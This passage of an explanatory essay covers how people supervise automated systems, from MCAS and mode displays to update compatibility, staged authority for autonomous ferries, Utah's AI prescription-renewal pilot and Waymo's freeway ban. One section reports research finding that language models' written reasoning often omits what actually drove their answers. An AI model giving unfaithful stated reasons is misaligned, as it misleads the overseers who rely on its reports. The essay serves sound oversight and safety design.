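A malfunctioning MCAS didn't behave like the fault that pilots had learned to recognise. It moved the stabiliser for about 10 seconds, and if the pilots moved it back with their trim switches, MCAS waited five seconds and started again. Pulling back on the control column normally interrupts an automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser, but not while MCAS is operating. The argument for not telling pilots about MCAS resembles the one for not teaching ferry supervisors about neural networks, which is that people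 need to know what to do and can leave the mechanism to engineers. The argument has some merit, but it failed here because MCAS changed both what the pilots saw and which of their actions worked. A supervisor's mental model has to include effects like these.

Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser without simulating the faulty sensor, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), so the test pilots didn't get the other warnings that the fault would cause. On the real flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and the pilots got alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, according to KNKT, or four, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*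 (2020). The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in 2012 and judged the result "catastrophic".

A different Lion Air crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before the crash. MCAS activated 12 times over about three minutes and 40 seconds before they found the solution, which was to switch off the stabiliser's electric motor. They did not know that MCAS existed, but their captain had discussed the aircraft's condition with an engineer beforehand, which KNKT thinks helped him identify the problem. On the accident flight, the captain kept control by repeatedly raising the nose with the trim switches. He then handed over to the first officer without describing the difficulty or how much trimming it took, and the first officer trimmed too little.

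KNKT believes that telling pilots about MCAS would have improved their chances, which seems right. But knowing about it might not have been enough, because crews also need to practise recovering. By the time an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling hard on the column. Flight data suggest that the switches were no longer in the cutout position about half a minute before impact, and MCAS activated again.

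### Displays of modes and intentions

Displaying the current mode doesn't always prevent mode confusion, since the Asiana cockpit had such a display. In a study published in 2007, Sarter and two colleagues tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and height, much more than at the mode indicators. They often failed to notice when the automation changed modes by itself, and sometimes they looked at the indicator but didn't work out what it meant for the aircraft.

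The study suggests showing the consequence of a mode as well as its name. "Nobody is controlling speed" is harder to misread than "HOLD". The Safety Critical Systems Club distinguishes push-style interfaces, which always show the information, from pull-style ones, which show it only on request. A ferry's mode belongs on a push-style display, because a supervisor who doesn't know that the mode has changed won't ask. The detailed radar history can be shown on request.

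Displays can also show what the machine is about to do. In a 2016 experiment by Joseph Mercado and colleagues, people directed simulated unmanned vehicles while software recommended plans for each mission. They became better at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones as the software showed more of its reasoning and its uncertainty about the outcome, and their workload didn't measurably increase. The result is encouraging for a shore centre, although choosing between plans is less urgent than answering an alert about an obstacle.

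Other skippers also need to know what the ferry is going to do. In *Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems*, Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues discuss a proposal for a live online chart that would show other vessels an autonomous ship's planned movements and whether it has detected them. They don't report a test of the chart, but they do have evidence of the need for this kind of information. In 2017, 19 of 21 reported accidents with Google's self-driving cars were rear-end collisions at traffic lights. They attribute these collisions to other drivers misjudging what the cars would do. A kayaker probably won't be looking at an online chart, so the ferry would also need a light or sound signal that people on the water can understand.

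### Displays of uncertainty

A supervisor who knows only that the ferry is right 95% of the time can't tell which cases it will get wrong. An uncertainty display is meant to help. In a 2006 experiment, John McGuirl and Sarter had 30 instructor pilots fly simulated approaches with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and half also saw its confidence in its current judgement. The pilots who saw its confidence had fewer stalls caused by ice, and were more likely to change their response when the first one wasn't working.

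In a 2013 study, Tove Helldin and colleagues tested 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated automated car in snow. Drivers with a display showing the car's estimate of its ability to keep driving spent more time looking away from the road, but took over faster when they had to. They also trusted the car less. A company that judged the display by trust or by attention to the road might have rejected it.

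These displays help only if the confidence figures are accurate. When a ferry reports 90% confidence that an object is a wave, it should be right about nine times in ten. The company has to check this separately for fog, rain and low sun, because figures that are accurate on average could be much too high in the conditions where supervisors need them most.

### Explanations

According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers try to reduce over-reliance mainly by getting people to weigh the evidence for themselves or by providing explanations to help them understand the AI and its reliability. In experiments, explanations often just make the AI's advice more persuasive, though they are attractive because they seem to give the supervisor something to check.

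*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's advice was correct in 75% of trials. The experimenters varied how much detail the advice contained and whether it came with explanations in ordinary language. The figures below compare two of the interfaces.

| | Simpler interface | Richer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode incorrect advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |

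People with the richer interface followed more of both the correct and the incorrect advice, and were no better at telling them apart. Assuming that overriding incorrect advice always produced the right answer, their overall accuracy rose from about 62% to 67%, which a company might report as a success. But they would have scored 75% by following the AI every time. The improvement also depends on the AI's accuracy. If its advice had been correct only half the time, the same behaviour would have given about 56% with either interface.

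For the ferries, it also matters how harmful each kind of error is. In 1,000 such trials, the richer interface would lead people to follow about 72 more pieces of correct advice and 21 more pieces of incorrect advice. It would do more harm than good if following incorrect advice was more than about 3.4 times as harmful as overriding correct advice. A departure into dangerous fog is far more than 3.4 times as harmful as a needless delay at the berth.

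Expertise offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions, but not much. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with crowd workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion made more mistakes than people who didn't, whether it came as a bare label, with written reasoning or with highlighted text. With the label alone, tutors were wrong in 66% of these cases and crowd workers in 75.5%. When the AI added only written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly. Fluent reasoning might cancel some of the benefit of expertise, though tutors kept their advantage when the AI added both reasoning and highlighting.

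Some help does seem to improve people's judgement. *Is That Clear?* describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations could make people rely more on a language model, whereas links to sources helped them reject its incorrect answers. Both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions, which is a drawback if a supervisor's best defence is to keep asking. The paper also describes designs that make people deliberate before they accept advice. These can reduce over-reliance, but people rate them less favourably, so the ferry company shouldn't let supervisors choose a screen by voting for their favourite.

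Sources may work better because people can check them. A supervisor can compare "North berth sensor: 720 metres" with the view from a shore camera, but "Safe to leave because visibility is adequate" includes nothing to check. The company already hides the ferry's assessment until the supervisor has entered a judgement on the fog, which makes the supervisor consider the evidence first. An explanation that appears afterwards is less likely to influence that judgement.

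The Safety Critical Systems Club also distinguishes *local* explanations, which concern a single output, from *global* ones, which concern the machine's behaviour across a wide range of inputs. The experiments above mostly tested help with individual decisions. A supervisor's mental model is mostly global knowledge, for example that the ferry detects kayaks poorly against a low sun, and an alert is a bad time to teach such knowledge.

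### Practice and manual work

The Club recommends teaching operators how a machine behaves in both normal and abnormal conditions. Describing a failure in a classroom may not be enough. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail. The experiment was small, and participants who checked more could still follow a wrong diagnosis.

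Failure training can also distort supervisors' mental model of the machine. If a ferry misses a kayak in every simulator session, supervisors may conclude that it often misses kayaks and start cancelling sensible manoeuvres. The instructor should tell them how often each failure really occurs, and include sessions in which the ferry is right and the supervisor's camera is misleading.

Periods of manual work keep people in practice and may also make them better monitors. In 1996, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people monitor an automated engine display in a flight simulation while doing other tasks. At first, participants missed most of the automation's failures. They then did the engine task by hand for 10 minutes, and detected significantly more failures once the automation took over again. Asiana's policy emphasised full use of automation, and the NTSB thought that with more manual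 flying in training, the pilot would most likely have noticed the falling airspeed and added power.

However, manual work doesn't preserve every skill equally well. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well despite little practice, but many had trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Steering an empty ferry from shore for an hour on a sunny day would maintain a supervisor's manual skills, but to practise diagnosis, the supervisor needs a simulator session in which the radar and the camera disagree and they aren't told which one is broken.

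### Learned systems and language models

Boeing's engineers could have written down exactly what HOLD does, but nobody can describe a kayak detector that learned from examples as completely. Its makers might find that it misses two kayaks in 100 in clear weather and nine in 100 in light fog, but they can't list in advance which kayaks it will miss. The supervisor's mental model of the detector therefore has to include error rates for different conditions and examples of actual misses, instead of the firm rules that would describe a conventional machine. The misses may look strange to a person, and a supervisor who clearly sees a bright orange kayak on camera could easily assume that the ferry has detected it too.

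Learned systems can also fail silently. The Safety Critical Systems Club singles out classifiers that are confidently wrong. Suppose the invented ferries misclassify 100 kayaks in a season and report low confidence for 70 of them. An uncertainty display would help with those 70, but for the other 30 it would show high confidence and falsely reassure the supervisor. Only a separate source of information, such as the shore radar or a call from another skipper, could reveal those errors. Supervisors should be taught this when they learn to read the display, because they may otherwise take high confidence to mean that they needn't look.

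Language models add another difficulty because they can give fluent reasons that had little to do with their answers. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions that included a hint to the answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Newer models have since replaced both, so these rates may be out of date, but a company would still need evidence about its own model before treating the model's stated reasons as a record of how it reached an answer.

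If the ferry company used a language model to answer supervisors' questions, a supervisor might ask it why ferry 7 stopped. The control software stopped the ferry, so the model can only guess at the reason unless it has that software's records. Even with the records, it may misreport them. The control software should therefore log the sensor reading and the rule that triggered each stop, and the screen should show that entry beside the model's answer. A supervisor who reads that the ferry stopped for a kayak can then check whether the ferry's radar detected one.

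## Testing supervisors' understanding and renewing it after updates

A ferry supervisor can finish the training, read every display correctly and still expect a ferry to detect a kayak that it will miss. The mistake may go unnoticed until the ferry meets such a kayak. The invented company therefore has to test what its supervisors expect the ferries to do, and repeat the test after software updates, because an update can make a correct belief false.

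### Questions, predictions, interventions and ratings

The best-studied test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). An instructor freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, asks what is happening, what it means and what will happen next, and compares the answers with those of experts who know the whole situation. In an alternative method, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the simulation keeps running, and people can look up the answer or put off the question until they are less busy.

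*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 earlier reviews and suggests SAGAT as current best practice. SAGAT detected a difference in 85.5% of 152 studies where researchers expected awareness to differ, for example between experts and novices, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. SPAM detected a difference in only 64%. Some of the expected differences may not have existed, so these figures are better for comparing the two methods than for judging how accurate either is.

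SAGAT's interruptions are a problem in real traffic, as *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* points out, and the ferry company can't pause harbour traffic for them either. Good awareness also doesn't guarantee good performance. Endsley pooled studies of the link between the two, and her figures average to a correlation of 0.46. But Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, found that she had averaged only the effects that were statistically significant or nearly so. When they included all 241 effects reported in 38 of the papers, the correlation fell to 0.29, which means awareness scores account for only about 8% of the variation in performance.

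*Predictions* test the mental model more directly. The instructor stops a recording just before the ferry acts and asks what it will do next and whether it will cope by itself. The instructor should also ask for the supervisor's reasoning, because a right answer can rest on a wrong reason. The test directs the supervisor's attention to the ferry that matters, so it can't show whether they would have noticed it among 12 on an ordinary shift.

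*Interventions* show what supervisors do under a real workload, but the reasons are often unclear. A supervisor who leaves a ferry alone may trust it or may be looking at another screen, and one who takes over may expect it to fail or just want the practice. Real failures are also rare, so a company could watch for months and learn little about how supervisors respond to them.

*Questionnaires* are easy to administer. Factual questions, such as at what visibility a ferry requests a handover, can reveal gaps in knowledge, though a supervisor may know a rule and fail to apply it. Supervisors' ratings of their own awareness are much less useful. Moens and colleagues report that most studies found no significant correlation between the most popular rating scale and tests such as SAGAT. The ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload instead, and people who have just done well may rate their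 awareness highly even if it was poor.

A supervisor's confidence in a machine is a poor substitute for being able to predict what it will do, even when that confidence is accurate on average. If an autonomous ferry can handle half of a set of difficult situations, a supervisor who is 50% confident in it has the right level of confidence but may not know which situations it can handle.

Changes in confidence are hard to interpret as well. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people learned whether an AI had been right, then rated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of the trials, the rating didn't change. The person may have learned nothing, or may have changed their mind too little to bother adjusting the rating.

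### A test with 40 recordings

For its own test, the ferry company replays recorded sensor data through the ferries' current software. It picks 20 situations that the software handles and 20 that it doesn't. A supervisor watches each recording up to the moment of decision and predicts whether the software will handle the situation.

| | Supervisor expects success | Supervisor expects failure |
|---|---|---|
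| Ferry copes | 18 | 2 |
| Ferry fails | 9 | 11 |

The supervisor is right in 18 + 11 = 29 of 40 cases, or 72.5%. But the dangerous error is expecting the ferry to succeed when it fails, because the supervisor would then not intervene. The supervisor makes this error in 9 of the 20 failures, or 45%.

Another supervisor might expect success in 11 of the first 20 situations and 2 of the second 20. This supervisor would also make 29 correct predictions, but with a dangerous error rate of only 10%. The two supervisors are equally good at telling the situations apart, with a sensitivity of about 1.4 on the measure that Douer and Meyer used for their factory inspectors. They differ in how readily they expect success. The first may need a reminder of the consequences of each mistake more than another lesson on radar. The second would interfere needlessly in 9 of the 20 situations that the ferry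 can handle, and needs to learn what the ferry does well.

The company has to select recordings of failures deliberately. If it chose recordings at random and the ferry failed in one of every 100, the first supervisor would score about 90% with the same understanding, while someone who always expected success would score 99%.

With this choice, supervisors may realise that failures are common in the test and become more suspicious than they are at work. The dangerous error rate on an ordinary shift could then be even higher than 45%. Twenty failures are also a small sample, so even if they fairly represent the ferry's failures, the supervisor's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 66%. The company needs fresh recordings for each test, or supervisors will remember the answers.

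### Why a better machine can make the team worse

A third supervisor predicts all 40 situations correctly. If this supervisor steps in whenever the ferry would fail, and always succeeds, the ferry and supervisor together handle all 40.

Then the company installs an update that fixes five of the failures and introduces three new ones. The ferry now handles 22 situations instead of 20, and the supplier can truthfully advertise a 10% improvement. But the supervisor's beliefs haven't changed, so they are now wrong about eight situations. The supervisor takes over needlessly in five of them and leaves the ferry to fail in the other three, so together they now handle 37 situations, three fewer than before.

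Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, introduced the idea of an update's *compatibility* with users' experience. They borrowed it from software engineering, where an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Their compatibility score is

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

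For the ferry update, this is 17/20, or 0.85.

Researchers used an online game to test how updating an AI affects the people who rely on it. Players judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and working out the answer without the AI earned nothing. Players could see some of each object's features, so they could learn that the AI was wrong about, for example, blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Players did better after the update if it introduced no new errors. If it did, they did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate AI, because they had to learn the AI's weaknesses again.

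The payoffs help to explain this result. A player who already knew the old AI's mistakes perfectly could expect to gain at most 15 cents from the update over the remaining 75 rounds, and accepting wrong advice once cost 16 cents. The experiment therefore shows that a better AI can make a team perform worse when mistakes are expensive, but not that this usually happens. The players' results stabilised again after the disruption, but they had feedback after every round, whereas a ferry supervisor may never find out that a departure was unsafe.

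Ordinary training does little to prevent new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of programs to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, giving the second program in each pair 25 times as much data. The second always performed better overall, but compatibility ranged from 0.76 down to 0.40. At 0.40, the new program was wrong in 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. The remedy they propose is to train the new version to minimise

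L + λD

where L is the usual penalty for errors, D is an extra penalty that applies only to cases the old version got right, and λ sets how much the extra penalty counts. They could raise compatibility somewhat with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could cost more.

Later researchers found the same problem in language models. They use the term *negative flip* for a case that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports negative flip rates that exceeded 60% at their highest, with more flips when the overall improvement was smaller. A company therefore shouldn't assume that supervisors need no retraining after a minor update. Adding a component trained for compatibility reduced the flips.

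It would help if the software could flag its own new errors after an update. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a signal of such errors in small language models released between 2023 and 2025, and found none that worked best for every task and update. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's low confidence picked out new errors well only among questions the old model was known to have answered correctly. Among those, it ranked a new error as riskier than another question 82% to 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Without knowing which questions the old model had answered correctly, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%.

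Developers can also keep the old version running alongside the new one and choose between their answers case by case. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes this method among several. On the ferries, this would be simplest at the berth, where the ferry can wait if the two versions disagree about whether it is safe to leave.

Compatibility matters most where a supervisor relies on knowing when the machine will fail. It matters much less for a last-second stop, because the supervisor has no time to correct the ferry. The company should judge an update to last-second stopping by how many collisions it prevents and causes, and should not reject a safer version just because it fails in unfamiliar ways.

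### Notes on changed behaviour

After an update, the company should first tell supervisors what has changed. A note such as "improved detection of small boats" would leave out the three new failures. The supplier should replay the company's recordings through both versions and list every situation where the outcomes differ, starting with the new failures.

The examples people see can greatly affect how well they judge an update. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected a simulated agent as it collected balls on a grid. Most then compared the old agent with an updated one and chose which to keep. Some watched both agents on the board where they had made their corrections, and others watched them on a board chosen to maximize the difference between the agents' scores. When the update had made the agent worse overall, 42.0% of the first group chose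 correctly, compared with 72.7% of the second. The two groups were about equally satisfied with the explanations, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed this difference.

Those participants weren't experts, and a grid is much simpler than a harbour. Still, the result suggests that the company should show supervisors an update's new failures side by side with the old behaviour, rather than let the supplier demonstrate the update only on the problems it was meant to fix. As in any failure training, the company should also say how common the new failures are.

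Supervisors also need practice with feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people became substantially better at interpreting an AI's confidence within 50 trials. A supervisor could work through 50 recordings in an afternoon, but might wait months to see all three new failures on the water.

### When to retrain

The Safety Critical Systems Club's objective PLT3-3 is that "appropriate training is provided for platform users and maintainers". The Safety Critical Systems Club expects suppliers to update learned systems more often than conventional ones, so it asks companies to consider the cumulative effect of many changes as well as each change alone. It suggests two ways to trigger retraining. A company can retrain at fixed intervals and limit the size and number of changes in between, or it can estimate the cumulative effect of the changes and retrain when this passes a threshold. (This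 is the 2022 wording, which an assessor should check against the later edition, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024).)

A threshold that considers only one update at a time can miss failures that accumulate over several updates. Suppose the ferry company retrains supervisors if an update introduces more than three new failures among the 40 recordings. Versions 4.3, 4.4 and 4.5 each introduce two, in different situations, so none triggers retraining. Yet by version 4.5, the ferries fail in six of the 20 situations that supervisors learned to leave to them on version 4.2. The company should compare each new version with the one on which a supervisor last passed the test.

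It should also count fixes as well as new failures. If each of the three updates also fixed two of the original failures, the ferries would still handle 20 of the 40 situations, but a supervisor who had understood version 4.2 perfectly would be wrong about 12 of the 40. Some changes, such as a new failure to detect kayaks, are serious enough to trigger retraining on their own.

The Club warns that companies may, consciously or not, cut retraining to save money until operation becomes unsafe, so the manager who pays for the training shouldn't be the only person who sets the threshold.

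### Retesting before restoring authority

After retraining, each supervisor should retake the prediction test with new recordings that include the kinds of situation the update changed. The pass mark should apply to the dangerous error rate, not overall accuracy. A supervisor who correctly predicts all 20 failures could still have a true error rate of up to about 14%, so the company should combine results from several tests before claiming that such errors are rare.

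Supervisors who have not yet passed the test can still hold a ferry at its berth, but only those who have passed should approve departures in fog. If the company has to install an urgent fix before anyone has taken the test, it can hold any ferry whose departure would need approval.

The company could also update two ferries first and the other ten later. The Club notes, under objective PLT2-2, that running different versions across a fleet gives some protection against an unknown fault that affects every machine, and lets a company try a change on a few of them. But supervisors would then need a mental model of each version and would have to remember which ferries run it. To avoid this, the company could assign both updated ferries to supervisors who have passed the test on the new version.

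### Reports back to the developers

When a ferry surprises its supervisor, either the software has done something its developers didn't intend or the supervisor's mental model is wrong. The developers need to know about both. The shore centre's screen could have a button that saves the last two minutes of sensor data and a space where the supervisor can write what they expected. Surprising successes are worth reporting too, since a supervisor who doesn't know that the ferry can now handle a regatta will keep taking over during one.

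The developers should answer each report with a fix, a correction to the training or an explanation. They should also add the recording to those used for testing. If several supervisors report the same surprise, the company should tell the others before the next scheduled retraining.

Supervisors can't report mistakes they don't notice. Under objective PLT1-6, the Club recommends reviewing data from operation for near misses and unusual behaviour. It recognises that a large fleet may produce too much data for anyone to analyse in full, so a company has to justify which data it examines. The ferry company could review every crossing in unusual conditions, plus a random sample of crossings with no reports.

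## Changing the division after deployment

Suppose the invented ferry company has run for a winter without an accident. Its supervisors still approve every departure when the lowest visibility reading is between 600 and 1,000 metres, and the operations manager wants the ferries to make that decision themselves. That might be sensible, since approvals cause delays and the supervisors have other work. But one accident-free winter is weaker evidence than it sounds. The division may also have changed already without anyone deciding to change it.

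### Extending authority in stages

A company can extend a machine's authority in stages, so that each stage produces evidence for the next. For departures in fog, the stages could look like this.

| Stage | Who does what | What opens it | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen advice | The ferry records what it would do. Supervisors decide without seeing the record | Simulator tests | Dangerous advice sends the software back to its developers |
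| Approval | The ferry proposes, and a supervisor approves or refuses every departure | Recorded advice that holds up when people check it against what the fog did next | Dangerous advice of a kind that supervisors miss |
| Sampling | The ferry decides, and supervisors review some departures afterwards | No serious error in enough comparable cases, judged by people who have shown that they catch errors | A serious error, or a software version without its own evidence |
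| Exceptions | The ferry decides, and people handle only the cases it refers to them | A long clean record under sampling, and proof that the ferry refers the right cases | A serious error in a case that the ferry didn't refer |

The hypothetical ferries are at the approval stage. Moving to sampling is the biggest step, because a mistake then reaches the passengers before anyone reviews it, and a review the next day can prevent only later mistakes.

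Returning decisions to human supervisors should be much easier than giving the machines more authority. Any supervisor on duty could be allowed to return a decision to the approval stage at once, while only the operations manager could extend the ferries' authority, after seeing the evidence. The company also has to keep enough supervisors to resume approving decisions, which it may forget to do once it has begun saving money.

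### What a clean record proves

If the chance of a serious error in each case is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper limit on the error rate, and it is the same rule that applied to late responses in the supervisors' drills. A clean record of 250 cases therefore shows only that the rate is below 1.2%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 cases. At 200 departures in fog each winter, the ferry company would need 150 winters.

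An error during the trial raises the requirement.

| Serious errors found | Upper limit | Limit after 250 cases | Cases needed to show less than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.2% | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.9% | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.5% | 63,000 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that every case gave the machine an opportunity to make the mistake. If five in 100 foggy departures are unsafe, 250 departures include only about 12 in which the ferry could wrongly decide to leave. With so few cases, the exact formula is more accurate than 3/n, and it gives an upper limit of 22%.

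The inference is also unreliable if reviewers miss errors. If supervisors notice only half of the ferry's errors, a record of 250 cases with no noticed errors is consistent with an error rate of 2.4%. The cases may also be less independent than they seem, since 250 departures on four foggy mornings cover only four periods of fog. And a record from winter fog is weak evidence about performance in summer, when there are more kayaks.

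In principle, the count restarts at zero with each new software version, since updates can introduce new errors. But a company that restarts the count after every failure gets another chance to pass by luck. If ten successive versions each have a true error rate of 1.2%, each has about a 5% chance of a clean run of 250, and the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The company should report the failed attempts along with the successful one.

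The company can simulate 300 unsafe departures instead of waiting for unsafe fog. If the ferry refuses them all, the rate of wrong clearances among unsafe departures is below 1%. With five unsafe departures in every 100, that would mean fewer than one wrong clearance in 2,000 foggy departures, provided that the simulated fog resembles real fog. The company could then begin with the band from 900 to 1,000 metres, where a mistake leaves the most room for recovery.

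If a rule reverses a stage after a single serious error, even a very good machine will eventually trigger it. A machine that makes one serious error in 10,000 cases, for example, has a 95% chance of making at least one in 30,000 cases. This is a reason to treat the reversal as a pause for investigation.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

The US state of Utah is trying a staged transfer in medicine. Software from Doctronic asks patients about their health and current medicines, then either recommends a renewal or refers the request to a doctor. It may not start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The service opened in January 2026 under an agreement that temporarily relaxes state rules.

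Under the original terms in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), doctors review prescription renewals for the first 250 patients before the renewals reach a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review renewals after they reach the pharmacy, and from then on they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists performance measures, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no thresholds for the software to meet.

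Fortune (2026) reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category, although the signed terms said 250 patients in all. The state has since changed the terms. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250 filled prescriptions, and the office must approve the move to the second phase. The state also removed two drugs from the list, butalbital (for headaches) and flecainide (for irregular heartbeats).

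Counting renewals by drug group is an improvement because the list of about 190 drugs runs from vitamin D to blood thinners. If only five of the first 250 renewals had been for blood thinners, finding no errors would have been consistent with an error rate of up to 45% for those drugs. But even if doctors found no serious errors in 250 renewals per group, the rate in each group could still be as high as 1.2%. If they found none in 1,250 cases, the rate could still be up to 0.24%, or 48 serious errors in 20,000 renewals. Doctronic could plausibly handle that many renewals, since its founders expected that tens of thousands of patients could use the service in its first year.

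Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9% they asked for more information, and a second doctor looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate. The software referred the remaining 28% of requests to doctors, who considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

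The 97% is the less useful of the two agreement figures. A second doctor was consulted only after a disagreement, and approval from either doctor counted as agreement, so the second opinion could only raise the figure. Both figures come from a small sample and from Doctronic's own doctors, who judged each renewal using information the software had gathered. If the software never asked about dizziness, the doctor reading its notes might approve the renewal too. The American College of Physicians argued in June that agreement rates alone don't establish that the software is safe to use independently, and that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

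After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, and the disagreements that Doctronic analysed carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Some harm could have gone unreported, because a patient with a side effect may not connect it with the renewal. The state has started an independent evaluation. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, adds that doctors agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with one another, so some of the 9% probably reflects ordinary differences between doctors.

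This makes it difficult to set a threshold for agreement. A second company, Legion Health, renews psychiatric medicines in Utah and does have numerical thresholds. The Utah Department of Commerce says that doctors must agree with Legion's software in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% would fail, but so might a human doctor whose decisions other doctors reviewed. Legion's software could pass the first test with four disagreements in 250, and if all four were serious errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate would be about 3.6%. It would be better to count serious errors separately, with a much stricter limit, and allow more disagreement about the rest.

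A co-founder of Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the requests that it referred to doctors too cautiously. The tuned version would approve borderline cases that the cautious version never approved, so the earlier record of approvals wouldn't cover them. Doctors' decisions on those referrals offer some evidence, but someone would still have to test whether the new version can tell the harmless requests from the rest. The state seems to be in no hurry for this change, since its data sheet calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, as quoted in ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*.

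The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the trial in a letter of 20 April, saying it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and asked for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined, pointing out that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That response addresses the danger in April well, but it doesn't address who should judge whether the software is ready for the next phase. The state has since formed a working group with the board.

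Seven months in, the trial was still in its first phase. In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The agreement's first term ran until October 2026, and the state said any extension would need a new decision. Either side can end the agreement at any time.

### California's freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in the state. On 5 November, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*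 (2026) quotes the DMV's finding that the company's freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering construction zones.

The DMV had seen this problem before. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo paused its freeway rides in May, filed a recall report in June describing more than a dozen entries into closed work zones, and resumed the rides later in the year. The cars' failure at the November closure therefore showed that the correction had not solved the problem.

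Waymo replied that the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and called them "largely isolated". Although the order covers only California, the company also stopped freeway rides in its other cities, and said it was working with the state to resume them. It also says that, overall, it has had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

That record could be accurate and still not address the DMV's concern. Few of those miles can have been driven beside a freeway work crew, so the average would barely change if the cars were dangerous there. The lack of collisions is also weak evidence. If three cars enter a closure and none of them hits anyone, the exact form of the 3/n rule allows a collision risk of up to 63% for each entry. When three cars running the same software make the same mistake in the same place, the mistakes don't look isolated and probably have a common cause.

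The DMV restricted Waymo's cars only in the conditions where it had evidence of a problem, and let them stay on city streets. To return to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV gave no timetable. Meanwhile, Potter reports, Waymo is testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, which puts a person back in charge of the decisions the cars got wrong.

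Deciding how much evidence is enough will be hard. If the cars passed 300 varied test closures without entering one, their entry rate would be below 1%. But if the fleet met, say, 100 closures a day, a rate just under 1% could still mean almost one entry a day.

### Changes that nobody decides on

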